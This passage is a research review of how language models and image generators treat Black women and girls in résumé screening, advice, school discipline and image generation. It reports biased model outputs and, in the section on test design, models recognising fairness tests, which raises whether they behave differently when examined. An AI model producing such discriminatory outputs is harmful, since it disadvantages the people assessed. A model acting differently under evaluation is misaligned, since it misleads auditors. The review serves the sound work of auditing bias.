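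Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested résumé screening without a chatbot. Three programs based on Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, turned résumés and job adverts into embeddings. The résumés closest to an advert by cosine similarity made the shortlist.

The experiment used 554 résumés and 571 adverts from nine occupations. Every applicant had the surname Williams and one of 20 first names chosen for their combination of race and gender. For each advert, Wilson and Caliskan shortlisted the 10 percent of résumés most similar to it, then checked whether one group appeared significantly more often than another. They did this with three programs in each of the nine occupations, which gave 27 tests for each comparison between groups.

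White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of the tests of race, and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. In the tests of gender, men's names did better in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. These percentages count tests, not applicants, so they do not measure how often a white applicant beat a Black applicant or how wide the gap was.

The results for narrower groups, converted here from percentages into numbers of tests, were less one-sided.

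| Names compared | First group did better | Second group did better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |

Black men's names fared worst, losing to white men's names in every test. Black women's names lost to white women's more often than they won, but did better than Black men's in two-thirds of tests. GritLM, one of the three programs, always favoured white women's names over Black women's, so all seven tests that Black women's names won came from the other two. Wilson and Caliskan compared only groups that shared a race or a gender, so they did not compare Black women with white men, which is the comparison most of the other experiments use.

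### Scoring résumés with a chatbot

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 made-up résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned experience, education and skills at random, so the groups would be equally qualified on average.

Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower. A Black name raised a woman's score by 0.16 points and lowered a man's by 0.30, so its effect was 0.46 points more favourable for women than for men. The overall gap between Black and white applicants was only 0.07 points because these opposite effects largely cancelled out.

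These gaps are small on a scale of 100, but they can matter near a cutoff. An employer that hired everyone who scored at least 80 would hire about 35 percent of applicants. Black women's chances of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. If 35 percent of white men were hired, the impact ratio of Black men to Black women would be about 0.92, well above the warning level of 0.8.

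The researchers later tested five models: Llama 3 70B from Meta, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI. All five scored women higher and most scored Black men lower, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). The article gives effect sizes only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it does not show how Black women compared with white women in the other four models.

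A study funded by the Wharton business school also found no sign of the traditional bias in favour of white men. Prasanna Tambe and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral the same résumés and interview transcripts with different names and pronouns. The models rated women and people of colour slightly above white men, often by a few percentage points, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. The pattern held when the researchers removed the transcripts or reworded the request. The magazine gives no separate figure for Black women.

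### Advice about named people

Black women fared worst in the experiment that tested GPT-4's advice. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) used 42 prompts about a named person, with questions such as how much to offer for her bicycle, what salary to propose or how likely she was to win an election. The prompts used 40 first names, with the surname Washington for Black people and Becker for white people. GPT-4 answered each combination of prompt and name 100 times, giving 168,000 responses.

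The researchers converted every result to a common scale so they could combine dollar amounts with probabilities. Excluding the sports questions, names associated with Black women had by far the worst outcomes on average. The researchers wrote some of the sports questions to bring out stereotypes favouring Black athletes. The results for individual requests vary much more.

| GPT-4's average answer | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
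|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle, no details | $226 | $81 | $86 | $61 |
| Offer for a car, no details | $19,165 | $18,270 | $16,375 | $16,444 |
| Offer for a house, no details | $360,700 | $336,275 | $383,590 | $319,690 |
| Software developer's salary, no details | $74,935 | $74,040 | $76,415 | $75,240 |
| Lawyer's salary, no details | $82,485 | $79,785 | $83,950 | $79,375 |
| Lawyer's salary, experience stated | $71,715 | $66,960 | $70,085 | $64,370 |

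GPT-4 offered Black women the least for the bicycle and white men much more than anyone else. The racial gap was $140 among men and $20 among women. For the house, a Black name raised a man's offer but lowered a woman's, so Black women's offer was about $39,000 lower than the separate gaps for race and gender would predict. When the request stated a lawyer's experience, GPT-4 offered Black women a salary 10 percent below white men's, roughly what the separate gaps would predict. For software developers, it offered Black women more than white women.

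The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 tended to put Black women at or near the bottom, but weaker evidence of a consistent bias against them beyond the biases against women and against Black people. GPT-4o, a later model, still gave Black women the lowest offer for the bicycle ($144, compared with $197 for white men), but it gave Black men the lowest offers for the car and the house.

### How much else the model knows

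One reason for the conflict is that a name matters more when a model has little other information. When Salinas and colleagues gave GPT-4 the bicycle's make and year, the gap between white men and Black women shrank from $165 to $15. When they added a published valuation, it shrank to $3. Similarly, Wilson and Caliskan found significant gender gaps in 63 percent of tests with full résumés, and in 85.2 percent when they cut each résumé down to a name and a job title. Résumé experiments should therefore usually find smaller gaps than experiments that ask about a bicycle without describing it.

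Adding information to a prompt can widen racial gaps in a model's answers, because the model may interpret the new facts by race. GPT-4 gave Black and white women and men about the same chance of winning a Chicago city council seat when the prompt included little or no information about the candidate. When Salinas and colleagues added that the candidate had raised $300,000, its estimate was 45 percent for Black women and 53 percent for white women. Adding details about a house for sale also widened the racial gap among women and reversed the one among men. Some of GPT-4's answers explicitly assumed that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

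This explains much of the variation in the size of the gaps, but not why Black women came out ahead in one experiment and behind in another.

### Common names and class

The white names in Wilson and Caliskan's main test were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, because the researchers chose names to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they repeated the test with white names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed. Black-associated names did better in 51.9 percent of tests and white-associated names in 22.2 percent.

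The right comparison depends on the question. If real Black applicants tend to have rarer names, a program that favours common names will put them at a disadvantage, whatever the cause. But to show that a program reacts to race itself, a researcher has to compare equally common names, and the well-known finding does not hold in that comparison. Wilson and Caliskan ran this check for race and gender separately, so it does not show how Black women would fare.

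The age of a name can also confuse the results. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 answers. The models more often chose names that were older, more popular, white and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. An experiment that compares recent, unusual Black names with long-established white ones therefore mixes the effects of age, popularity and race.

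Names also suggest class. A low offer for Tanisha's bicycle may reflect a guess that she is poor, and none of the hiring and advice experiments above separates that guess from one about race. She gets the same low offer either way, but American law distinguishes between singling people out by race and disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a racial group without singling it out. Salinas and colleagues regard their results as possible evidence of disparate impact. The experiments also provide little evidence about the many Black women with names like Sarah.

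A model may not infer the race that a name is meant to signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. When they asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users with Black-associated names, it answered "Black" in 9 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the list of names, compared with 99 percent when the request stated that the user was Black.

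The choice of signal could also reverse the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage, and the difference was too large to be chance. Names mostly showed little difference between Black and white users, while dialect and plain statements often showed more. So a name-swap experiment that finds no gap does not rule out bias against a Black woman whom the model identifies in some other way. Tonneau and colleagues did not report results for Black women separately.

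### Whether safety training overshot

An and colleagues and the Wharton researchers suggest that companies have overcorrected, so that training meant to remove bias against women and Black people now favours them. The best evidence comes from comparing older and newer models. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to call an applicant for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, one Black-associated and the other white-associated. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by gender.

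| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black (points) | Men's callback rate minus women's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
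| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose only the white applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer don't affect the gap. No later model significantly favoured white applicants or men.

This fits the idea that training overshot and that newer models have moved back towards neutrality, but the evidence is limited. The "before" group consists of one model. An and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. The two studies may have used different versions or different questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91 percent of applicants in the later study, so a name could change the decision only on the weakest applications. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation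 advice is a matter of concern* (2025) notes a similar conflict between two earlier studies of a single version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening while the other found none.

Overshooting also cannot explain all of the older results. The programs that Wilson and Caliskan tested were further trained to match texts, not to give answers that people approve of, yet Black women still did better than Black men. GPT-4 suggested low offers for Black women's bicycles even though its developer had tried to reduce bias. Perhaps such training works best in settings where discrimination is a familiar problem, such as hiring, and less well in others, such as buying a used bicycle. Researchers could test this by running the same requests on one model before and after its safety training, which none of these studies did.

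Gao and colleagues give no figure for Black women, and it cannot be worked out simply by adding the race and gender gaps, because race had opposite effects on men and women in An and colleagues' experiment. Black women may still have done best, since most of the later models favoured both Black applicants and women.

### Order and test design

When a model compares several applicants at once, their order can affect the result. If an experiment always listed the white applicant first, a preference for whoever was listed first would look like a preference for white applicants.

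Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two openly available models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 397B. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four, in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. Being listed first moved an applicant up the ranking by 0.11 places on average. In standardised units, this effect was almost twice the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings (0.094 against 0.049), although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

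None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants scored about 0.05 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, and their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower. The study could have missed small gaps, especially in rankings for loans and medical care. It also reports race and gender separately, so it does not show how Black women fared.

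Vohra and Ravikiran found that an apparent racial gap in one part of their own experiment arose because the Black names had ended up on weaker applications. Black applicants seemed to get clearly lower ratings when the instructions changed, but comparing the same applications removed almost the whole gap. This kind of error could mislead other researchers.

Models also recognise some of these tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four applications that were identical except for the names, the models always ranked the applicants equally. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. When the models saw one application at a time and described the request in their own words, they did not call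 it a bias test, so recognition is less likely to explain the résumé scores.

Young and Matthews report some of the few 2026 results that compare Black women directly with white men. They gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and signalled race and sex either through a name or by stating them. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was significant after correction, and every difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid evidence is less conclusive because their smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patients got the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of responses from one configuration and 93 percent from another.

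### From a score to a job

These experiments measure a model's answers, but employers decide how to use them. The researchers assumed the 10 percent shortlist and the 80-point cutoff. A company that interviews every qualified applicant might never act on a gap of a third of a point, while one with thousands of applications for one job might reject people over a smaller gap. Recruiters may overrule the scores or never look at applicants below the cutoff. Commercial products also add their own instructions and filters, so a result for GPT-3.5 does not show how a product built on it behaves. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) points out that few laws require audits of such products.

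The experiments also assume equal numbers of equally qualified applicants from each group. Real applicants differ in where they studied, where they live and how they write. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés were more likely to use words like "cared" and "volunteered", and men's "repaired" and "competed". A program that marks down words like "cared" will disadvantage women, but a name-swap experiment will not detect this because both copies of the résumé contain the same words. For the same reason, an employer cannot solve the problem just by removing names.

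A name-swap experiment also cannot detect Black women who never applied, perhaps because the advert did not reach them or earlier rejections had discouraged them. Only an employer's records can show how many Black women applied and how many the system turned away.

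## Black girls: experiments on perceived age and blame

Researchers studying girls have mainly asked whether AI models reproduce adultification by treating Black girls as older or more to blame than white girls. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) ran what they believed were the first tests of this. They found the bias in some models and some tasks, but not in the task most directly about guilt.

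### Ratings of girls by race

Between November 2024 and April 2025, Jane Castleman and Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton University asked seven language models to rate Black, white, Asian and Latina girls from 1 to 5 on ten traits. Seven of the traits were linked to adultification, including "defiant", "sassy", "mature" and not needing protection. The other three ("sweet", "kind" and "gentle") were a neutral comparison. Each model answered each question 50 times per group.

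| Model | Adultification traits: Black girls | Adultification traits: white girls | Gap | Gap on neutral traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.79 | 2.06 | +0.73 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.67 | 3.35 | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.35 | 3.47 | +0.88 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.66 | 3.70 | +0.96 | +0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.83 | 3.12 | +1.71 | +0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.50 | 3.19 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
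| GPT-4o | 1.83 | 2.42 | −0.59 | +0.77 |
| *Average* | 3.66 | 3.04 | +0.62 | +0.43 |

Six of the seven models rated Black girls significantly higher than white girls on the adultification traits. The seventh, GPT-4o, tended to rate white girls higher. The largest gap was in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which gave Black girls close to the maximum score.

The neutral traits serve as a control because a model might rate Black girls higher on every trait. If it rates them as both more defiant and more gentle, the higher "defiant" rating alone is poor evidence of a stereotype. Black girls' ratings on the neutral traits averaged 0.43 points higher than white girls', so only about 0.19 of the 0.62-point gap is specific to adultification.

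That average also combines different results from the two companies' models. In the five Llama models, the gap averaged 0.92 points on the adultification traits and 0.38 on the neutral ones, but in both OpenAI models the gap was larger on the neutral traits.

The scale probably exaggerates the contrast for some Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both gave Black girls an average of 5.0 on the neutral traits, the highest possible score, which limited how large the neutral gap could be. The two smallest Llama models gave neutral scores well below the maximum, and their adultification gaps were still larger than their neutral gaps, by 0.34 and 0.16 points. The adultification traits also include "innocent", on which a high score should count against the bias, and Castleman and Korolova do not say whether they reversed the scoring for it.

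Castleman and Korolova included Asian and Latina girls to check whether the models treated every minority differently from white girls. Across the seven models, the average on the adultification traits was 3.17 for Asian girls, 3.50 for Latina girls and 3.66 for Black girls. The models therefore did not rate all minority girls alike, though Latina girls were much closer to Black girls than to white girls. GPT-4o gave its highest ratings to Latina girls (3.03) and its lowest to Black girls. The researchers suggest that its developers may have overcorrected, in which case the correction for Black girls missed Latina girls.

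### Outcomes for two named girls

Castleman and Korolova's other test of language models was less direct than asking how defiant Black girls are, a question people seldom ask a chatbot. They gave four of the models two girls' first names, one associated with white girls and the other with Black, Asian or Latina girls. The model had to invent a profile of each girl and assign her one of two outcomes, such as suspension or detention. The test used 25 names for each group and 240 requests for each type of decision, with the order of names and outcomes shuffled.

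The bias score is a difference between two proportions:

bias = share of Black girls given the harsher outcome − share of white girls given the harsher outcome

A score of 0 means the model treated the groups alike, and a score of 1 means every Black girl and no white girl got the harsher outcome. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs and suspends one girl in each. If it suspends the Black girl 58 times and the white girl 42 times, its score is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, the same as GPT-4o's.

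| Outcome associated with adultification | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of a minor crime, not wrongly accused | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Suspension, not detention | 0.16* | 0.04 | 0.14* | 0.09* |
| More romantic experience | 0.14* | 0.05 | 0.11* | 0.03 |
| Test for a sexually transmitted infection | 0.20* | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

*Significant at the 5 percent level after correction for the number of tests.*

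The clearest result was in school discipline, where three of the four models suspended Black girls significantly more often. No model showed a significant bias in deciding who was guilty. The results section reports no evidence for the claim in the paper's introduction that models more often presume Black girls guilty. Castleman and Korolova suspect that developers have worked harder to remove bias from decisions about crime, because regulators watch that area more closely, but they did not test this explanation.

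The larger model in each family was more biased than the smaller one. This would be worrying if it were true of models generally, but two pairs are too few to show that, and the models in each pair probably differ in more than size.

GPT-4o rated Black girls as less defiant and less mature than white girls, but suspended them more often. Castleman and Korolova interpret this as the difference between explicit and implicit bias, comparing it to people who reject a stereotype but still act on it. However, the rating test stated the girls' race, while the suspension test used names and forced a choice between two girls. Young and Matthews point out that in an earlier audit, switching between rating and ranking affected results about as much as race and gender did. So the format may explain some of the reversal.

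The profiles also show how the bias enters. Llama 3.1 70B invented a 16-year-old called Erin who talks back to teachers and is struggling with her parents' divorce. She gets a week's detention and a meeting with a counsellor. The Black girl it invented, Latasha, is 17, fights a classmate and damages property, and is suspended for three days. Most teachers would punish Latasha more severely whatever her race. In this example, the model made up worse behaviour for the Black girl rather than punishing the same behaviour differently.

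This makes the test a good measure of the associations a model produces when given only a name. It is a much weaker guide to how the model would respond if a teacher described a real incident, since the model would no longer have to generate one. Schools also don't normally have to choose which of two girls to suspend, and forcing that choice turns even a slight preference into a difference in outcomes.

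Here too, the bias may not be limited to Black girls. GPT-4o's suspension score was 0.16 for Black girls, 0.12 for Latina girls and 0.00 for Asian girls. Neither test included boys, so the results, like those of the Georgetown study of adults' attitudes, cannot show whether Black girls face a bias that Black boys do not.

### Perceived age in generated pictures

Castleman and Korolova also studied 1,440 pictures of Black and white girls, 360 from each of four image generators. Every request stated the girl's race and gave her age as 10, 14 or 18. They recruited 192 people in the United States to estimate each girl's age and rate her clothing, and six people judged each picture. A third of the raters were Black and a third were white; half were women.

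| Stated age | Meta | Playground | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2* | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2* | +3.5* | +2.5* | −0.5 |

*Years by which raters thought the Black girls looked older than the white girls. Asterisks again mark significance at the 5 percent level.*

Black girls looked older in pictures from Meta's generator and from Playground, an openly available model. In Stable Diffusion's pictures they looked younger at 10 and older at 18, and FLUX's pictures showed no significant difference at any age. Raters also scored the modesty of the clothing on a five-point scale. In Playground's pictures, Black girls' clothing was rated less modest at all three ages, by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The gap for Meta's generator was 0.2 to 0.3 points and was significant only at age 10. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no significant gap.

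The gaps of 2.2 and 3.5 years come from pictures of 18-year-olds, who are legally adults in most places. For girls under 18, the only significant gap in perceived age consistent with adultification was Meta's 1.2 years at age 14. In the Georgetown study of attitudes, by contrast, the gaps were widest between the ages of 5 and 14. The evidence from the pictures that some generators make Black women and girls look older is therefore stronger for young women than for children.

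The bias could have come from the raters, who may overestimate a Black girl's age in any picture. Rater bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pool of raters saw no consistent gap in the pictures from Stable Diffusion and FLUX, but it may have widened the gaps for the other two models. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge the problem and note that the raters largely agreed with one another, but people who share a bias will also agree. Asking the same raters to judge photographs of real girls of known age would have shown how far off their estimates were.

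### Behaviour plans and feedback in schools

Some teachers already use AI to draft plans for pupils who misbehave. In August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, published an assessment of four AI assistants for teachers. It tested two of them, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, for bias in behaviour plans. The testers described a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran this description 50 times with names associated with white pupils and 50 times with names associated with Black pupils, half of them girls' names and half boys', according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

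Chalkbeat reports that the plans for Black-coded names were more punitive overall and gives three examples from Gemini. The plan for Annie recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's plan recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for desired behaviour, while Kareem's recommended only clear expectations and teaching him other ways to behave.

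In these examples, the Black boy got the least support. The difference between Annie and Lakeesha is subtler, and an immediate response isn't necessarily a harsh one. Common Sense Media said the contrast was a tendency across many plans, according to Prothero's *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (2025). But neither news report gives the size of the gap, and at most 25 plans from each tool had a Black girl's name. Google and MagicSchool said they could not reproduce the result. Google still switched off the shortcut that offered teachers such plans while it investigated, and MagicSchool said it already tells teachers not to enter pupils' names.

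Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Prothero that the individual plans for Black-coded names had looked good to him. He saw the pattern only when he compared all of them with all the plans for white-coded names. A teacher who asks for one plan for one pupil can't make that comparison, so careful reading is a poor safeguard. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans, because the tools have too little information about the child.

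*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) includes a smaller experiment on a similar tool, though it did not mention gender. The tool, Khanmigo, is an assistant from the education non-profit Khan Academy that can draft the legally binding plans American schools write for disabled pupils. In July 2024, the researchers asked it for plans for an eight- or nine-year-old who was struggling in maths and good at sports, changing only the stated race. Small-group or one-to-one teaching appeared in 81 percent of the 21 plans for white pupils and 28 percent of the 25 for Black pupils. Timers to keep the child on task appeared in 10 percent of the plans for white pupils and 48 percent of those for Black pupils.

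Those gaps are large, but the researchers typed the pupil's race into the box meant for a disability. They also got different plans by adding blank spaces to the same request, so many of the plans may be near copies of one another. The test shows that the product could respond to race in a harmful way, but not how often this happened when teachers used it.

Bias can also look like kindness. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds, changing only the description of the writer. When the description gave a minority race, the models often offered more praise and less substantial criticism. A girl who hears only that her essay is powerful doesn't learn how to improve it. The praise resembles the flattering portraits of Black women in the *Marked Personas* study, whose method Tan and colleagues adapted.

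Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects on the comments. This matters because, as The Hechinger Report points out, teachers are unlikely to tell an AI system a pupil's race. Tan and colleagues varied race and gender separately, so they have no result for Black girls.

Schools now have less official help with these problems. In December 2026, the Trump administration scrapped more than 100 US Department of Education guidance documents, including one on AI bias, according to *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026).

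### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Education Week (2026) notes that school products commonly use the models in the essay study, so older models can remain in classrooms after companies release newer ones. But results for GPT-4o cannot show how its successors treat Black girls.

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest test of newer models, though it does not repeat Castleman and Korolova's. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, to act as school counsellors and answer multiple-choice questions about 900 descriptions of pupils. Each description came in 15 versions, which called the pupil "a student" or added a label such as "African American female" or "low-income".

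When the models had no other information about the student, they rated Black girls 0.37 points higher than the unlabelled student on a four-point scale in advice about college. Family income had a stronger effect. In planning for life after school, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 above. GPT-5.2 was the least biased model.

When the description was negative but vague, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", the models also scored Black girls 0.50 points above the unlabelled student in planning for life after school. Most other labelled groups got a similar boost. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that favourable treatment in college advice may come from overcorrection in training.

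These results do not contradict the earlier finding on suspensions, because advice about college is a different task. The study included a discipline scenario, but the paper gives no figure for how severely the models would punish Black girls. It also compares Black girls with an unlabelled student, not with a white girl, whom the models may have rated differently.

The study helps explain why invented scenarios produce such large gaps. Labels changed the scores by an average of 0.19 points when the descriptions were vague and 0.07 when they included facts such as grades and attendance. Castleman and Korolova's models were given only a name. A more realistic test would give current models the same detailed incident report, one pupil at a time, under the names of Black and white girls and boys, and compare the punishments they recommend.

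## Image generators: stereotyped and missing Black women

People who ask an image generator for a picture of a doctor usually don't specify race or gender, so the generator has to supply them. Researchers have found that several recent generators rarely depict a Black person in response to such requests. Most of these studies counted race and gender separately, so there is less evidence about Black women than the number of studies suggests.

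### How an audit works

Researchers use neutral requests, such as "a doctor", to test whom an image generator draws by default, and requests that name an identity, such as "a Black woman doctor", to test how it draws people with that identity. As with language models, they repeat each request many times. People or software then label the apparent race, gender or skin tone of each face, and the researchers compare the totals with a benchmark, such as workforce statistics.

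In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. They wrote 150 requests for a person with a particular job, surname or home area, and generated 100 pictures from each. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the faces by race, then compared the results with US census figures for the same jobs, surnames and places.

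### What counts as missing

Whether Black women are missing from a set of pictures depends on how many the auditor expected. Mucher and colleagues note that 5 percent of American lawyers are Black. If half of those lawyers are women, the expected share of Black women varies widely across three reasonable benchmarks.

| Benchmark for 100 pictures of a lawyer | Black women expected |
|---|---|
| American lawyers today | 2 or 3 |
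| The American population | about 7 |
| Equal shares for four racial groups and two genders | 12 or 13 |

A generator that drew three Black women would match their share of the profession but fall well short of their share of the population. Which share a generator should match depends on how the pictures will be used. Pictures for an article about today's law firms might reasonably match the profession, but a school careers poster that did so would present the effects of past exclusion as normal.

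Even a benchmark for one job can be uncertain. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared pictures with American workforce figures for gender. For "cleaner" it used 46 percent women, an average of the official categories for janitors (about 29 percent women) and maids (about 89 percent).

A single score can also hide who is missing. Mucher and colleagues measured total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between each group's share of the pictures and its share of the benchmark, then halves the sum:

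distance = ½ × Σ |share of pictures − share of benchmark|

A score of 0 means the generated images match the benchmark exactly, and 1 means they do not overlap. Suppose the benchmark is 60 percent white, 13 percent Black and 27 percent other groups. A generator whose images are 80, 3 and 17 percent scores 0.20. One whose images are 50, 33 and 17 percent also scores 0.20, although it shows eleven times as many Black people. In the actual test, Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census (0.45) but generated too few white faces, while Imagen scored 0.31 and underrepresented Black people the most.

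### The audits of 2023

The best-known early audits tested models that companies have since replaced. According to Mucher and colleagues, Federico Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 10 requests, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues generated 30 for each of 146, and Bloomberg journalists generated 300 for each of 14.

Bianchi and colleagues found that prompts naming no race or gender still produced pictures that exaggerated existing inequalities. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) reports that explicitly asking for the opposite of a stereotype had only a limited effect. Luccioni and colleagues found that white people and men dominated pictures of about 150 jobs (cited in Gupta and Brown). Bloomberg found that women made up 7 percent of the doctors in Stable Diffusion's pictures, compared with 39 percent of real doctors (cited in Hammad and Sowah, 2025,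 *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*).

None of these figures is specific to Black women. Mucher and colleagues note that these audits averaged the shares of white and non-white people before comparing them with the census. A generator could do well on that measure by drawing Asian men. An early comparison by Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi did look at skin tone and gender together, and found a noticeable lack of darker-skinned women in Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, according to *The Digital Mirror* (2025).

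In another 2023 study, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan examined how Stable Diffusion depicts "a person". According to Balestrio's summary, the pictures most resembled light-skinned Western men and least resembled non-binary and non-Western people. The model also sexualised women from non-Western regions and made them look alike. This is evidence about women of colour more broadly, because "non-Western" covers many women who are not Black and leaves out Black women in America and Europe.

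### Missing from ordinary and high-status pictures

In January 2026, Balestrio tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He asked each model for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each, and classified the faces with software.

| Out of 1,600 pictures | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,499 (93.7%) | 470 (29.4%) |
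| White people | 1,535 (95.9%) | 1,550 (96.9%) |
| Black people | 0 | 38 (2.4%) |

Gemini drew women almost every time, but the software classified none of them as Black. An audit of gender alone would have missed this. Black women made up at most 2.4 percent of GPT's pictures. Balestrio counts 38 Black people in them but does not separate them by gender. Google and OpenAI have since released newer image models.

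The pattern extends to jobs. In one study, all three models tested tended to draw too few Black people. Gemini classified the people in only 172 of about 15,000 Imagen pictures as Black. Whenever the census share of Black people for a job, surname or place was above 5 percent, Imagen's share was lower. The three models were more accurate for software developers, but only because few real software developers are Black. The study tested cheap, fast versions of the models, and the companies' better ones may behave differently.

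Newer versions of an image generator do not necessarily produce more images of Black people. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Overall, 9.7 percent of the faces were Black, and the share of white faces rose from 56.7 percent in the oldest version to 62.0 percent in the newest. Judges were the job most often shown as white, at 68.8 percent. Only 24 percent of the faces were women. Gupta and Brown did not report the share of Black women, but if women also made up 24 percent of the Black faces, Black women appeared in about 2 percent of the pictures.

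Black women can also be missing from the negative stereotypes. *GLEaN* (2026) rated the skin tone of faces associated with different labels on a ten-point scale, where 10 is darkest. The faces for "doctor", "lawyer" and "judge" were men rated 5 or 6, while those for "convict" and "felon" were men rated 9 and 8. A generator that associates crime with dark skin and with men harms Black men most directly, and it leaves Black women out of both sets of pictures.

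Naming an identity in a prompt makes image generators more likely to show a person of that identity, but may also lead them to stereotype that person. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people of 206 nationalities doing everyday activities. People wore traditional clothes in 28.4 percent of the 2,060 pictures, sometimes when the clothes didn't suit the activity. Sub-Saharan Africans were among those disproportionately shown this way.

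### Lighter skin and altered faces

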